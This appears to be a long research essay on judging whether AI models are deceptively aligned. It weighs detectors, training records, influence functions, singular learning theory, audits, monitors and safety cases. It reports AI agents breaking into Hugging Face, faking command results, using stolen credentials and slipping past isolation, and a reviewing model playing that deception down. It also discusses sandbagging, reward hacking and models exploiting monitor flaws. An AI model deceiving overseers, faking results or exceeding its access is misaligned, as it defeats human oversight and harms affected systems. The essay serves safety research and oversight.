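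There is a reasonable case for using detectors early. If a model's first attempts at deception are clumsy, a detector might catch them, and training could steer the model away from deception before it learned a subtler kind. This would fit Hubinger's view that deception may be easier to prevent than to detect. But the argument assumes that the model must go through a clumsy stage first, which nobody has shown.

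Developers can also use detectors without putting their scores in the reward. Goodfire suggests using its probes to stop attempts when a model cheats and to find broken or impossible tasks that encourage cheating, so developers can fix them before training continues. This puts less direct pressure on the probe, but some remains because developers would still be more likely to leave in place tasks that encourage undetected cheating.

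Another compromise is to train on some detectors and hold others back as tests. Cundy and Gleave recommend that developers who use a lie detector to label training data also add held-out monitoring. *Steering RL Training* compared ways to prevent reward hacking and found that penalties worked better than screening out bad attempts, but it also observed models learning to exploit flaws in monitors. A monitor not used in training could help developers notice this.

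After a model is trained on one detector's reports, how well a second detector catches the remaining deception depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose detector A catches 80 of 100 deceptive responses, and training on its reports leaves only the kinds it missed. If detector B catches 80 percent of all deceptive responses and its errors are independent of A's, it will catch about 16 of the 20 that A missed. But if both detectors learned from similar examples, B might catch only 2 of those 20. Its recall would then fall from 80 percent to 10 percent, even though the model was never trained on B's reports.

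Developers can estimate this before training by measuring how many of A's misses B catches. This requires labeled examples of deception that A misses, which are scarce for deceptive alignment. Even with such examples, training might produce a kind of deception they don't include. Developers would also have to avoid retraining the model until B stopped raising alarms, because that would make B part of the selection process too.

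## Non-behavioral evidence other than interpretability

Developers can examine a network with a detector, but they also know how they designed and trained it. The argument by elimination for interpretability works only if this knowledge is useless against deceptive alignment.

### Why training might prefer a deceptive model

Many networks can fit the same training data. Which one training produces depends on inductive biases, the tendencies of the training process to produce some solutions rather than others that score equally well. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022), an edited talk, gives an example. Researchers train a network to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another, then swap the colors. Sorting by either color or shape would have worked in training, but after the swap the network always sorts by color. Hubinger asks whether training has a similar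 bias toward either aligned or deceptive models.

He compares three models that all understand perfectly what the developers want. The first has the intended goal built in. The second aims at whatever the developers want and works out what that is. The third has an unrelated long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, and does what the developers want so that it can pursue that goal later. The counting argument is that only one goal makes a model of the first kind, while almost any long-term goal makes one of the third.

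The simplicity argument is based on how much information it takes to specify each model. Suppose a model consists of knowledge about the world, a procedure for choosing actions, and an objective. All three models need the same knowledge and procedure, so only the objectives differ. The objective "gold coins, forever" has a short description even when the developers' intended goal is complicated and takes a long one.

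The two arguments are closely related. Suppose the objective occupies 20 bits. If the intended goal fixes 15 of them, the other 5 can take any value, so 2⁵ = 32 settings produce that goal. If the coin goal fixes only 5, 2¹⁵ = 32,768 settings produce it. A random choice would produce the coin goal 1,024 times as often, which puts the intended goal at a 10-bit disadvantage. Hubinger thinks developers might overcome 10 bits by fairly modest means, but that 10,000 bits might force them to redesign training completely. He doesn't know how large the real disadvantage is.

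Selecting for speed favors the aligned models, because the coin collector needs extra computation to work out that pleasing its developers will eventually bring it coins. But Hubinger doubts that developers could select for speed without making models perform worse. In an experiment on translation, the networks just large enough to fit the training data did worst on new data. Rewarding short written reasoning might help a little, though he expects deception to survive on hard problems.

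*Scheming AIs* weighs the same considerations differently. Carlsmith points out that every capable model has to represent honesty, human values and reward in detail, so a deceptive model can be simpler only in how it connects such concepts to its motives. He guesses that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning needed for deception substantially outweighs this advantage. Developers might increase this disadvantage by putting models under time pressure or by making real opportunities to escape harder to distinguish from traps.

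Both arguments treat training as a choice among finished models, but the order in which a model learns things may matter too. In a game where the coin is always at the right edge, a model may first learn the rough goal of going right. Correcting such a goal takes many small steps, each improving the score less than the last. Hubinger argues that once the model understands training, extending the rough goal into the distant future is a shortcut, because it gives the model a reason to use everything it knows about its developers' wishes to score well. Carlsmith questions whether training could make that change gradually, with every step improving the score. He adds that before a model understands its situation, training penalizes long-term goals whenever they reduce reward.

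Hubinger concludes that training will produce deceptive models by default. Carlsmith puts the probability at about 25 percent for a model that is coherently goal-directed, understands its situation, performs somewhat better than humans, and was trained by standard methods on long real-world tasks.

### The same argument applied to addition

Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that counting gives absurd results elsewhere. For example, researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers using 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost every function that gets those 992 right gets most of the others wrong, so counting would lead us to expect the network to fail on new problems. But networks trained this way generalize. Networks that generalize badly also exist, often with weights close to those of networks that generalize well. Researchers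 have produced them by rewarding failure on unseen data, and they fit their training data almost perfectly but do no better than chance on anything else.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when nothing favors any of them. The result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with a puzzle about chords, which are straight lines between two points on a circle. The puzzle asks how likely a random chord is to be longer than a side of the largest equilateral triangle that fits inside the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. In the discussion, the essay's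 author adds that very few of the possible genomes for an animal as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily.

Defenders of the counting argument, including Hubinger, answer that they don't treat every function as equally likely. More settings of a network's weights produce simple functions than complicated ones, so counting settings correctly predicts that a network will learn addition. One commenter then asked what counting still added if simplicity decides the result, and gave the example of an agent that had learned to go right instead of collecting a coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed the problem, although many bizarre rules would also have fitted those episodes.

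Another commenter replied that this agent was incapable of scheming. If a model can scheme, any long-term goal would lead it to give the right answers in training, so new training examples can't rule any of those goals out. That seems right, and it makes the addition example much less damaging. But the argument depends on the model having a goal separate from its habits. Belrose and Pope think networks mostly learn habits that particular situations activate, and that people then describe those habits as goals. They put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

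The disagreement affects how developers should read every other kind of evidence. Suppose an audit catches half of deceptive models and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest:

| Probability of deception before the audit | After a clean result | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 14% | 94% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 5% |

Someone who starts from Carlsmith's estimate would treat an alarm as near proof of deception, while someone who starts from Belrose and Pope's would think it was probably a false alarm. But both estimates apply equally to all models trained in the same way, so neither can distinguish between those models.

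Knowing how a model was trained can improve an estimate of how likely it is to be misaligned. In early 2024, Hubinger gave a 5–10 percent chance that training a large model only to predict text would cause catastrophic misalignment, and a 20–25 percent chance that extensive reinforcement learning would, if the tasks involved influencing the world over long periods, such as running a company. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he lowered the first figure to 1–5 percent because much larger models had remained predictors. He still considered the second kind of training the most worrying, but said developers had hardly begun it. Applying his argument to a particular model therefore requires knowing what tasks its developers trained it on.

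### Training records and an accident at OpenAI

Training records can also reveal that behavioral evidence is weaker than it looks. When OpenAI announced its study of whether models can control their reasoning, Korbak, Carroll and Baker referred to the company's ongoing commitment not to apply optimization pressure directly to the chains of thought of its frontier reasoning models. OpenAI later scanned past runs with a new system for detecting such training and found that some graders, the language models that score responses during reinforcement learning, had been able to read the chain of thought. One of the affected models was GPT-5.4 Thinking, the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for high capability in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

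Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the evidence from an investigation that Carroll and colleagues at OpenAI published in May 2026. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, graders that saw the model's reasoning scored 1.5 percent of the attempts. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on their scores, and the model's monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, without a noticeable change in monitorability.

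The reviewer mostly agreed that the damage was probably small, but described how these checks could have missed it. Suppose the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1 percent of the affected attempts, and the graders lowered its reward only in those attempts. That would be 15 attempts in every million (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake). The graders' overall scores and the model's monitorability on ordinary tests would look normal, but the model could still have learned to stop mentioning its aims.

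Whether so few attempts could teach it this depends partly on the amount of training, which OpenAI keeps secret. In all but one of OpenAI's experiments, grading affected more attempts than in any of the released models, and it didn't noticeably change the reasoning. But those experiments measured properties such as how confident the reasoning sounded, and training might suppress rare remarks about aims at a different speed. The reviewer estimated perhaps a 3 percent chance that something like this had happened, and said OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 percent of the concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

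The records showed that graders had read the model's reasoning, which no test of the finished model could have revealed. Developers therefore know that the model's silence about its aims is slightly weaker evidence than they had thought. But the records can't show whether the model had any aims to conceal.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how Anthropic made the same kind of mistake more than once. The exposure in 8 percent of reinforcement learning episodes reported for Claude Mythos Preview also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. When the models continued work that contained sabotage, Mythos Preview's reasoning failed to match its actions much more often than theirs did, and the accident is a less convincing explanation for this difference if it affected all three. If their exposure was similar, something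 else probably caused most of the difference, perhaps Mythos Preview's greater ability to reason without writing its reasoning down.

A complete record would also have to cover a model's predecessors. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, so a model could inherit guarded reasoning from a predecessor even if nobody graded its own reasoning. Outsiders usually have to trust the developer's account. The Redwood reviewer said OpenAI's published evidence would not convince someone who suspected the company of reporting selectively.

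### Tracing an output to its training examples

Even complete records may be too large to interpret. An aim that arose from millions of ordinary tasks would also leave no document describing it, unlike the objective planted in the 2025 auditing game. Influence functions are another way to search, since they estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular output.

The method asks how the trained weights would change if one example counted slightly more. Suppose a model has a single weight w, and two training examples pull it toward 1 and 3. The loss, which training tries to make small, is (w − 1)²/2 + (w − 3)²/2, so training settles on w = 2. If the second example counted 10 percent more, w would rise by about 0.05. For a network with many weights, the effect on an output f of giving example z a little more importance is approximately

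−∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z)

∇L(z) is how the loss on the example changes with each weight, and ∇f is how the output changes with each weight. H measures how strongly the rest of the data keep the weights from moving. In the small example, H is 2 and the slope of the second example's loss is −1, so the weight moves by 0.5 for each unit of extra importance, which gives the 0.05.

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied an approximation of this method to language models with up to 52 billion weights. In larger models, the most influential examples tended to share ideas with the output, not just wording. An example's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases appeared in the opposite order, which showed a limitation in how the models generalized.

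Hubinger lists influence functions among the tools that could help developers learn which data lead to which generalization. They might show, for example, that a model's refusal to be shut down came mainly from science fiction in its training data. But developers need an output to apply them to. If a deceptively aligned model writes correct code, the most influential training examples may be other correct code, as they would be for an aligned model. Influence functions also use the network's weights, so by a broad definition they are a kind of interpretability.

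### Watching a model develop

Developers regularly save copies of a model's weights during training, so they can use interpretability on a checkpoint from before the model was capable of deception, as Hubinger recommends. They can also use checkpoints to learn the order in which abilities appeared. If a model behaved well before it knew anything about training, its good behavior at that time can't have been a strategy for getting through training.

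This reassurance is limited because later training could still change the model's goals, and good behavior on simple early tasks is weak evidence of good behavior on harder ones. Language models also learn a lot about machine learning from papers in their training data before reinforcement learning starts to shape how they act. By the time a model has anything like a long-term goal, it may already know enough to protect that goal.

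Singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that Sumio Watanabe developed, offers a way to decide which checkpoints to examine. In a neural network, many different weight settings compute the same function. The theory measures how many settings near a solution are almost as good. The volume of nearby settings that raise the loss by at most ε shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε gets smaller.

With one weight and a loss of w², the acceptable settings lie between −√ε and √ε, so λ is 1/2. With two weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂², they fill a circle of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is only w₁², the second weight can take any value, and λ is again 1/2 even though the model has two weights. A low λ therefore indicates a simple solution, in the sense that it leaves much of the network free. The counting argument can then be stated in terms of the volume of acceptable settings.

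The theory predicts that an idealized learner with n training examples will prefer the solution with the smallest nL + λ ln n, where L is the solution's average loss and λ measures its complexity. Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.11 and λ = 10, and a complicated one has L = 0.10 and λ = 50. With 1,000 examples, the totals are about 179 and 445, so the learner prefers the simple solution. With 100,000, they are about 11,115 and 10,576, so it prefers the complicated one. The learner can therefore switch suddenly from one kind of solution to another as the number of examples grows. Real training differs from this ideal, so researchers have to check whether its switches follow the same pattern.

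Researchers have found something similar in small models. Hoogland and colleagues (2024) estimated λ throughout a two-layer language model's training. The training divided into stages, and changes in λ coincided with changes in the model's behavior and internal structure. The model first learned which words tend to follow each other, then common longer phrases, and later how to continue a pattern from earlier in the same text.

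These stages concern a tiny model's abilities, and detecting a new goal in a large model might be much harder. Once a model is deceptively aligned, its exact goal no longer affects the loss. Carlsmith mentions the possibility that the goal would then "float around" among others that motivate the same behavior. In that case, λ might show that the network could change without affecting the loss, but not which goal it had. A sudden change in λ earlier in training could still help researchers choose which two checkpoints to compare.

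### How much a model can think without writing

Information moves through a transformer's layers in only one direction, so the architecture limits how long a chain of reasoning the model can complete without writing anything down. Suppose a model has 80 layers and a problem takes 200 steps, each of which depends on the last and needs at least one layer. The model needs at least three passes to solve the problem, and has to carry results between them in the text.

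This limit would be non-behavioral evidence because it holds whether or not the model cooperates, and developers can confirm the number of layers without querying the model. But it is hard to know the minimum number of steps a task needs. Adding 1,024 numbers one after another takes 1,023 steps, but adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on, takes only ten rounds. A model might also have memorized part of a solution and so need fewer steps. Nobody has shown that every way of planning a deception requires more steps than a large model has layers. A design that fed activations back to earlier layers without turning them into text would also remove the limit.

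Researchers therefore also measure what models can do in practice. *Think Fast* (Gould et al., 2026) studies how long a task models can complete without a chain of thought. This measurement is behavioral, although it concerns hidden reasoning. If a model without a chain of thought fails on tasks that take a person ten minutes, developers might infer that it would have to write down a plan that would take a person an hour to devise. But developers would be assuming that the model tried, and a deceptively aligned model would benefit from failing.

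Developers could check for this by training the model on similar tasks with known answers, which works fairly well for finding other hidden abilities. Even an accurate measurement would mainly help against elaborate schemes, since deciding to keep cooperating might take only a few steps.

### From training history to a place to look

Policies A and D, which differ only when the input contains the factors of RSA-2048, would have identical training records and the same number of layers. Developers could use the records to estimate how often such training produces a model like D, but they couldn't tell whether it had done so this time.

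If developers could show that a kind of training almost never produces long-term aims, they might not need to look inside each model it produced. Current theory is far from showing this, and estimates of the risk range from 0.1 percent to a probable default. For now, knowledge of training is more useful for deciding which models to inspect closely and where to start, such as the checkpoints before and after a model starts long real-world tasks.

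Repeating a training run can also give interpretability researchers a second model to compare with the first, which they usually lack. When OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, it compared how well monitors could read the two versions. Researchers could also compare the versions' activations, for example when each answers questions about its aims. Because two runs always differ somewhat by chance, researchers would need several runs of each kind. A consistent difference between the two kinds would then be evidence that grading had changed how the model represents its aims, even if both versions gave the same answers.

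## How much confidence current methods can support

Audits, detectors and training records can all change the estimated probability that a model is deceptively aligned. Developers need to know by how much before they release a model, but most of the numbers needed to calculate this are unknown. The calculations below therefore use illustrative inputs, though the results show which unknowns matter most.

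If 100 of 1,000 models are deceptively aligned, a developer who knows nothing else about one of them should put its chance of being deceptive at 10 percent. If an audit catches 80 percent of the deceptive models and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others, it clears 20 deceptive models and 855 others. A model that passes then has a 20 in 875 chance of being deceptive, or 2.3 percent.

Now suppose there is an even chance that the audit can't detect this kind of deception, in which case it flags deceptive models only 5 percent of the time, as often as it flags innocent ones. For a single model, the calculation is the same as if the audit couldn't detect half of the 100 deceptive models. On average, it clears 10 of the 50 it can detect and 47.5 of the 50 it can't. The chance that a model is deceptive after a clean result is then 6.3 percent.

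The developer could respond by running more audits. How much they help depends on whether they share the blind spot:

| Clean results | Chance that the model is deceptive |
|---|---|
| One audit with no blind spot | 2.3% |
| Two independent audits with no blind spot | 0.5% |
| One audit that may be blind | 6.3% |
| Two audits with the same possible blind spot | 5.5% |
| Ten audits with the same possible blind spot | 5.3% |
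| Two audits with separate possible blind spots | 3.9% |
| Three audits with separate possible blind spots | 2.4% |

Repeating an audit hardly helps because the 50 undetectable models pass as often as the 900 innocent ones. The chance that a passing model is deceptive can't fall below 50 in 950, or 5.3 percent, however many audits the developer runs. A more sensitive audit has the same limit, even if it catches every deceptive model outside the blind spot. Evidence that reduced the chance of a blind spot from 50 to 10 percent would lower the chance of deception after a single clean audit from 6.3 to 3.1 percent. Developers would therefore gain more from finding out whether an audit works on deception that nobody planted than from running it again.

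Real tests can easily share a blind spot, for example when a model recognizes them all as tests. Repeated judgments by one model can share a blind spot too. In the AgentDecept study of misleading reports, Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash judge each run three times and combined the votes. This reduces random errors, but if Gemini consistently misclassifies a certain kind of report, all three votes will probably be wrong. Gemini was also one of the nine models tested, so it judged its own reports.

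### Measuring how often an audit fails

Developers would have to estimate an audit's recall (the share of deceptive models it catches) from model organisms, and they have tested few of them. In Anthropic's trial of its own audit, a researcher correctly identified all three saboteurs. But an audit with 37 percent recall would still catch three in a row about 5 percent of the time, so the result doesn't rule out recall that low at the usual 95 percent confidence. If an audit had 37 percent recall and raised no false alarms, a clean result would lower a 10 percent chance of deception only to about 6.5 percent.

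Stronger claims need far more evidence. For a single audit to lower the chance that a model is deceptive from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, it would have to catch about 99.1 percent of deceptive models, assuming it wrongly flags 5 percent of innocent ones. Showing with 95 percent confidence that an audit catches even 99 percent would require testing it on about 300 model organisms without a miss. The AuditBench collection has 56, with 14 different behaviors among them.

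Even 300 successes would be evidence only about deceptive models that resemble the organisms tested. Testing more organisms of the same kind improves the estimate of recall outside the blind spot but does little to show how likely a blind spot is, so the 50 percent in the example is more of a guess than the 80 percent.

### When most alarms are false

A monitor checks individual episodes of a model's work, and serious deception may be very rare among them. Suppose a monitor catches 95 percent of deceptive episodes, raises false alarms on 1 percent of the rest, and watches a million episodes, of which one in 10,000 is deceptive. It catches 95 of the 100 deceptive episodes and raises 9,999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred is true. If each alarm takes ten minutes to review, people would spend almost 1,700 hours finding those 95 episodes.

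A second monitor can reduce this work if its mistakes differ from the first's. Suppose it checks only the flagged episodes and confirms 90 percent of the true alarms and 1 percent of the false ones. About 86 true alarms and 100 false ones remain, so nearly half are true. But if both monitors tend to flag the same harmless episodes, and the second confirms half of the false alarms, fewer than 2 percent of the remaining alarms are true.

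How likely an alarm is to be true also depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro misled users most often, while Claude Opus 5 never did in any run where the judge reached a decision. An alarm from the same monitor would therefore be more likely to be true for Gemini. These rates cover reports about everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, and don't show how often a model has hidden aims. A score of zero also doesn't rule out rare deception. Even if the judge had reached a decision on all 477 of the benchmark's pressured tasks, finding no deception would show with 95 percent confidence only that the rate was below about 0.6 percent, 60 times the rate in the monitoring example.

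When a monitor misses 5 percent of deceptive episodes, those misses may be correlated. If they were independent, a model that attempted sabotage ten times would almost certainly trigger an alarm. But once one copy of a model finds a way past the monitor, it might use that method every time or pass it on to other copies.

### What the Hugging Face investigators examined

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 shared methods in this way, exchanging messages even though OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another. Many had impossible tasks and wanted to cheat, and they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts. One agent published a method for faking the recorded results of commands, and others copied and improved it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found such fakes in at least 96 transcripts,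 about 7 percent of the total. These were all small tests, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler fakes.

The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' original written reasoning and a record of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. Their report doesn't mention any examination of activations. In the blog essay *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) notes that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" never appear in the 91-page report or in OpenAI's own 51-page report. Someone at OpenAI may have examined activations without publishing the results, but METR's published findings rest on behavioral evidence.

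The investigators had little opportunity to do anything else. About 95 percent of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, which OpenAI deactivated and encrypted after the incident. METR couldn't query it, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. In principle, OpenAI could still recover most of the activations by running the model again on the saved transcripts, because activations depend only on the weights and the text. The faked command results shouldn't prevent this, since the transcripts recorded the same faked results that the agents saw.

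Henry is partly right to object that the investigators relied on the system's description of itself, which the agents had a motive to falsify. But the transcripts and messages also record what the agents did, and the agents don't seem to have manipulated their written reasoning, since a search for attempts to do so found none. Many agents wrote openly that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. The text was therefore good evidence of what happened and probably of why, although it couldn't reveal an aim that the agents never wrote down or acted on.

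The investigators could also measure how much they were missing, because they had two records of the same events. They picked random messages and tried to find the transcript of the agent that had written each one. This showed that their early set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected, covered only around 30 percent of the activity. With the final set, they found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and the probable agent behind another six. Auditors looking for deceptive alignment can't check their work this way, because they have no second record of a model's aims.

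Errors in reading the transcripts were harder to measure. The transcripts contained far more text than three people could read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, although copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. Their first search for deception missed the faked command results. In another case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The copy of Sol that reviewed the transcript didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second copy to check, it replied that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

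So the second review repeated the first one's mistake and made it worse. METR found no case in which Sol lied about its analysis, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed one. A model from a different company, or a probe, might have been less likely to share Sol's bias. But a probe would have needed a very low false-positive rate on transcripts this long.

### What developers claim

Developers can present their evidence as a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes as an organized argument, backed by evidence, that one particular deployment of a system would be safe enough. The kind of deployment matters, since a model safe enough to answer customers' questions may not be safe enough to work on its own successor. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York review this approach in light of its long use in safety-critical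 industries, with deceptive alignment as a case study.

A developer can make a safety case against deceptive alignment by arguing that the model isn't capable of scheming, that its scheming couldn't cause serious harm, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that it is aligned. Only the last argument is directly about the model's aims, and interpretability could contribute most to it. The others depend mainly on what the model can do, so developers have to make sure that it isn't underperforming on purpose.

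In a 2024 discussion of safety cases, Anthropic said that a case should ideally put a limit on the probability of catastrophe. In its hypothetical example, developers could not rule out that their model was able to cause a catastrophe, strategically underperform on tests or undermine monitoring. They might have circumstantial evidence that the model wasn't deceptive, but this wouldn't be enough for a simple argument.

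Anthropic's 2026 risk report bases its case on limits to what the models can do, while interpretability has a supporting role in the company's alignment assessments. This is easier to defend than claiming to have ruled out hidden aims. But it depends on covert capabilities staying weak, and Mythos 5.2 reportedly has stronger ones than earlier models.

Henry quotes OpenAI as saying that its current chain-of-thought monitoring system, which wasn't running during the Hugging Face incident, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about what they were doing. But OpenAI made this judgment afterwards about one incident, and it provides little evidence about the system's recall on a model like GPT-6 Astra, which reveals less in its reasoning.

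The best published example of internal evidence correcting a behavioral result is still Anthropic's experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which misaligned behavior appeared after researchers subtracted directions for evaluation awareness from the model's activations. According to Henry's summary of the system card, the model's output had mentioned suspecting a test in more than 80 of the 100 scenarios before the change. Subtracting random directions had no such effect, so the misbehavior probably wasn't just a result of disturbing the activations. But the rate of misaligned actions stayed at 5 percent or less in most settings, and the highest rate was no worse than the previous model's 11 percent. Anthropic thought that recognizing a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, and didn't conclude that the model was scheming.

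Changing the activations exposed a blind spot in the behavioral test that more scenarios of the same kind would not have revealed. The experiment doesn't show how often such a method would miss a model that was hiding its aims.

Outsiders can check few of the numbers behind a safety case. According to Henry, Paul Christiano said in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026 that the evidence needed to forecast the next few months of AI progress was "closely held proprietary information". If a developer published its audit's record on model organisms and its monitor's false-positive rate, others could repeat the calculations with their own starting estimates.

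They would also need to know whether the safeguards are likely to fail together. In the earlier example of an audit with an even chance of a blind spot, the chance of deception after a clean result is 6.3 percent. If the developer adds a monitor that catches 95 percent of serious sabotage attempts, and its failures are independent of the audit's, the chance that the model is deceptive and would get its first attempt past the monitor is about 0.3 percent. If the monitor instead misses every attempt by models in the audit's blind spot, that chance is 5.3 percent. Each safeguard's measured recall is the same in both cases, so a safety case that multiplies their failure rates needs separate evidence that they fail for different reasons.
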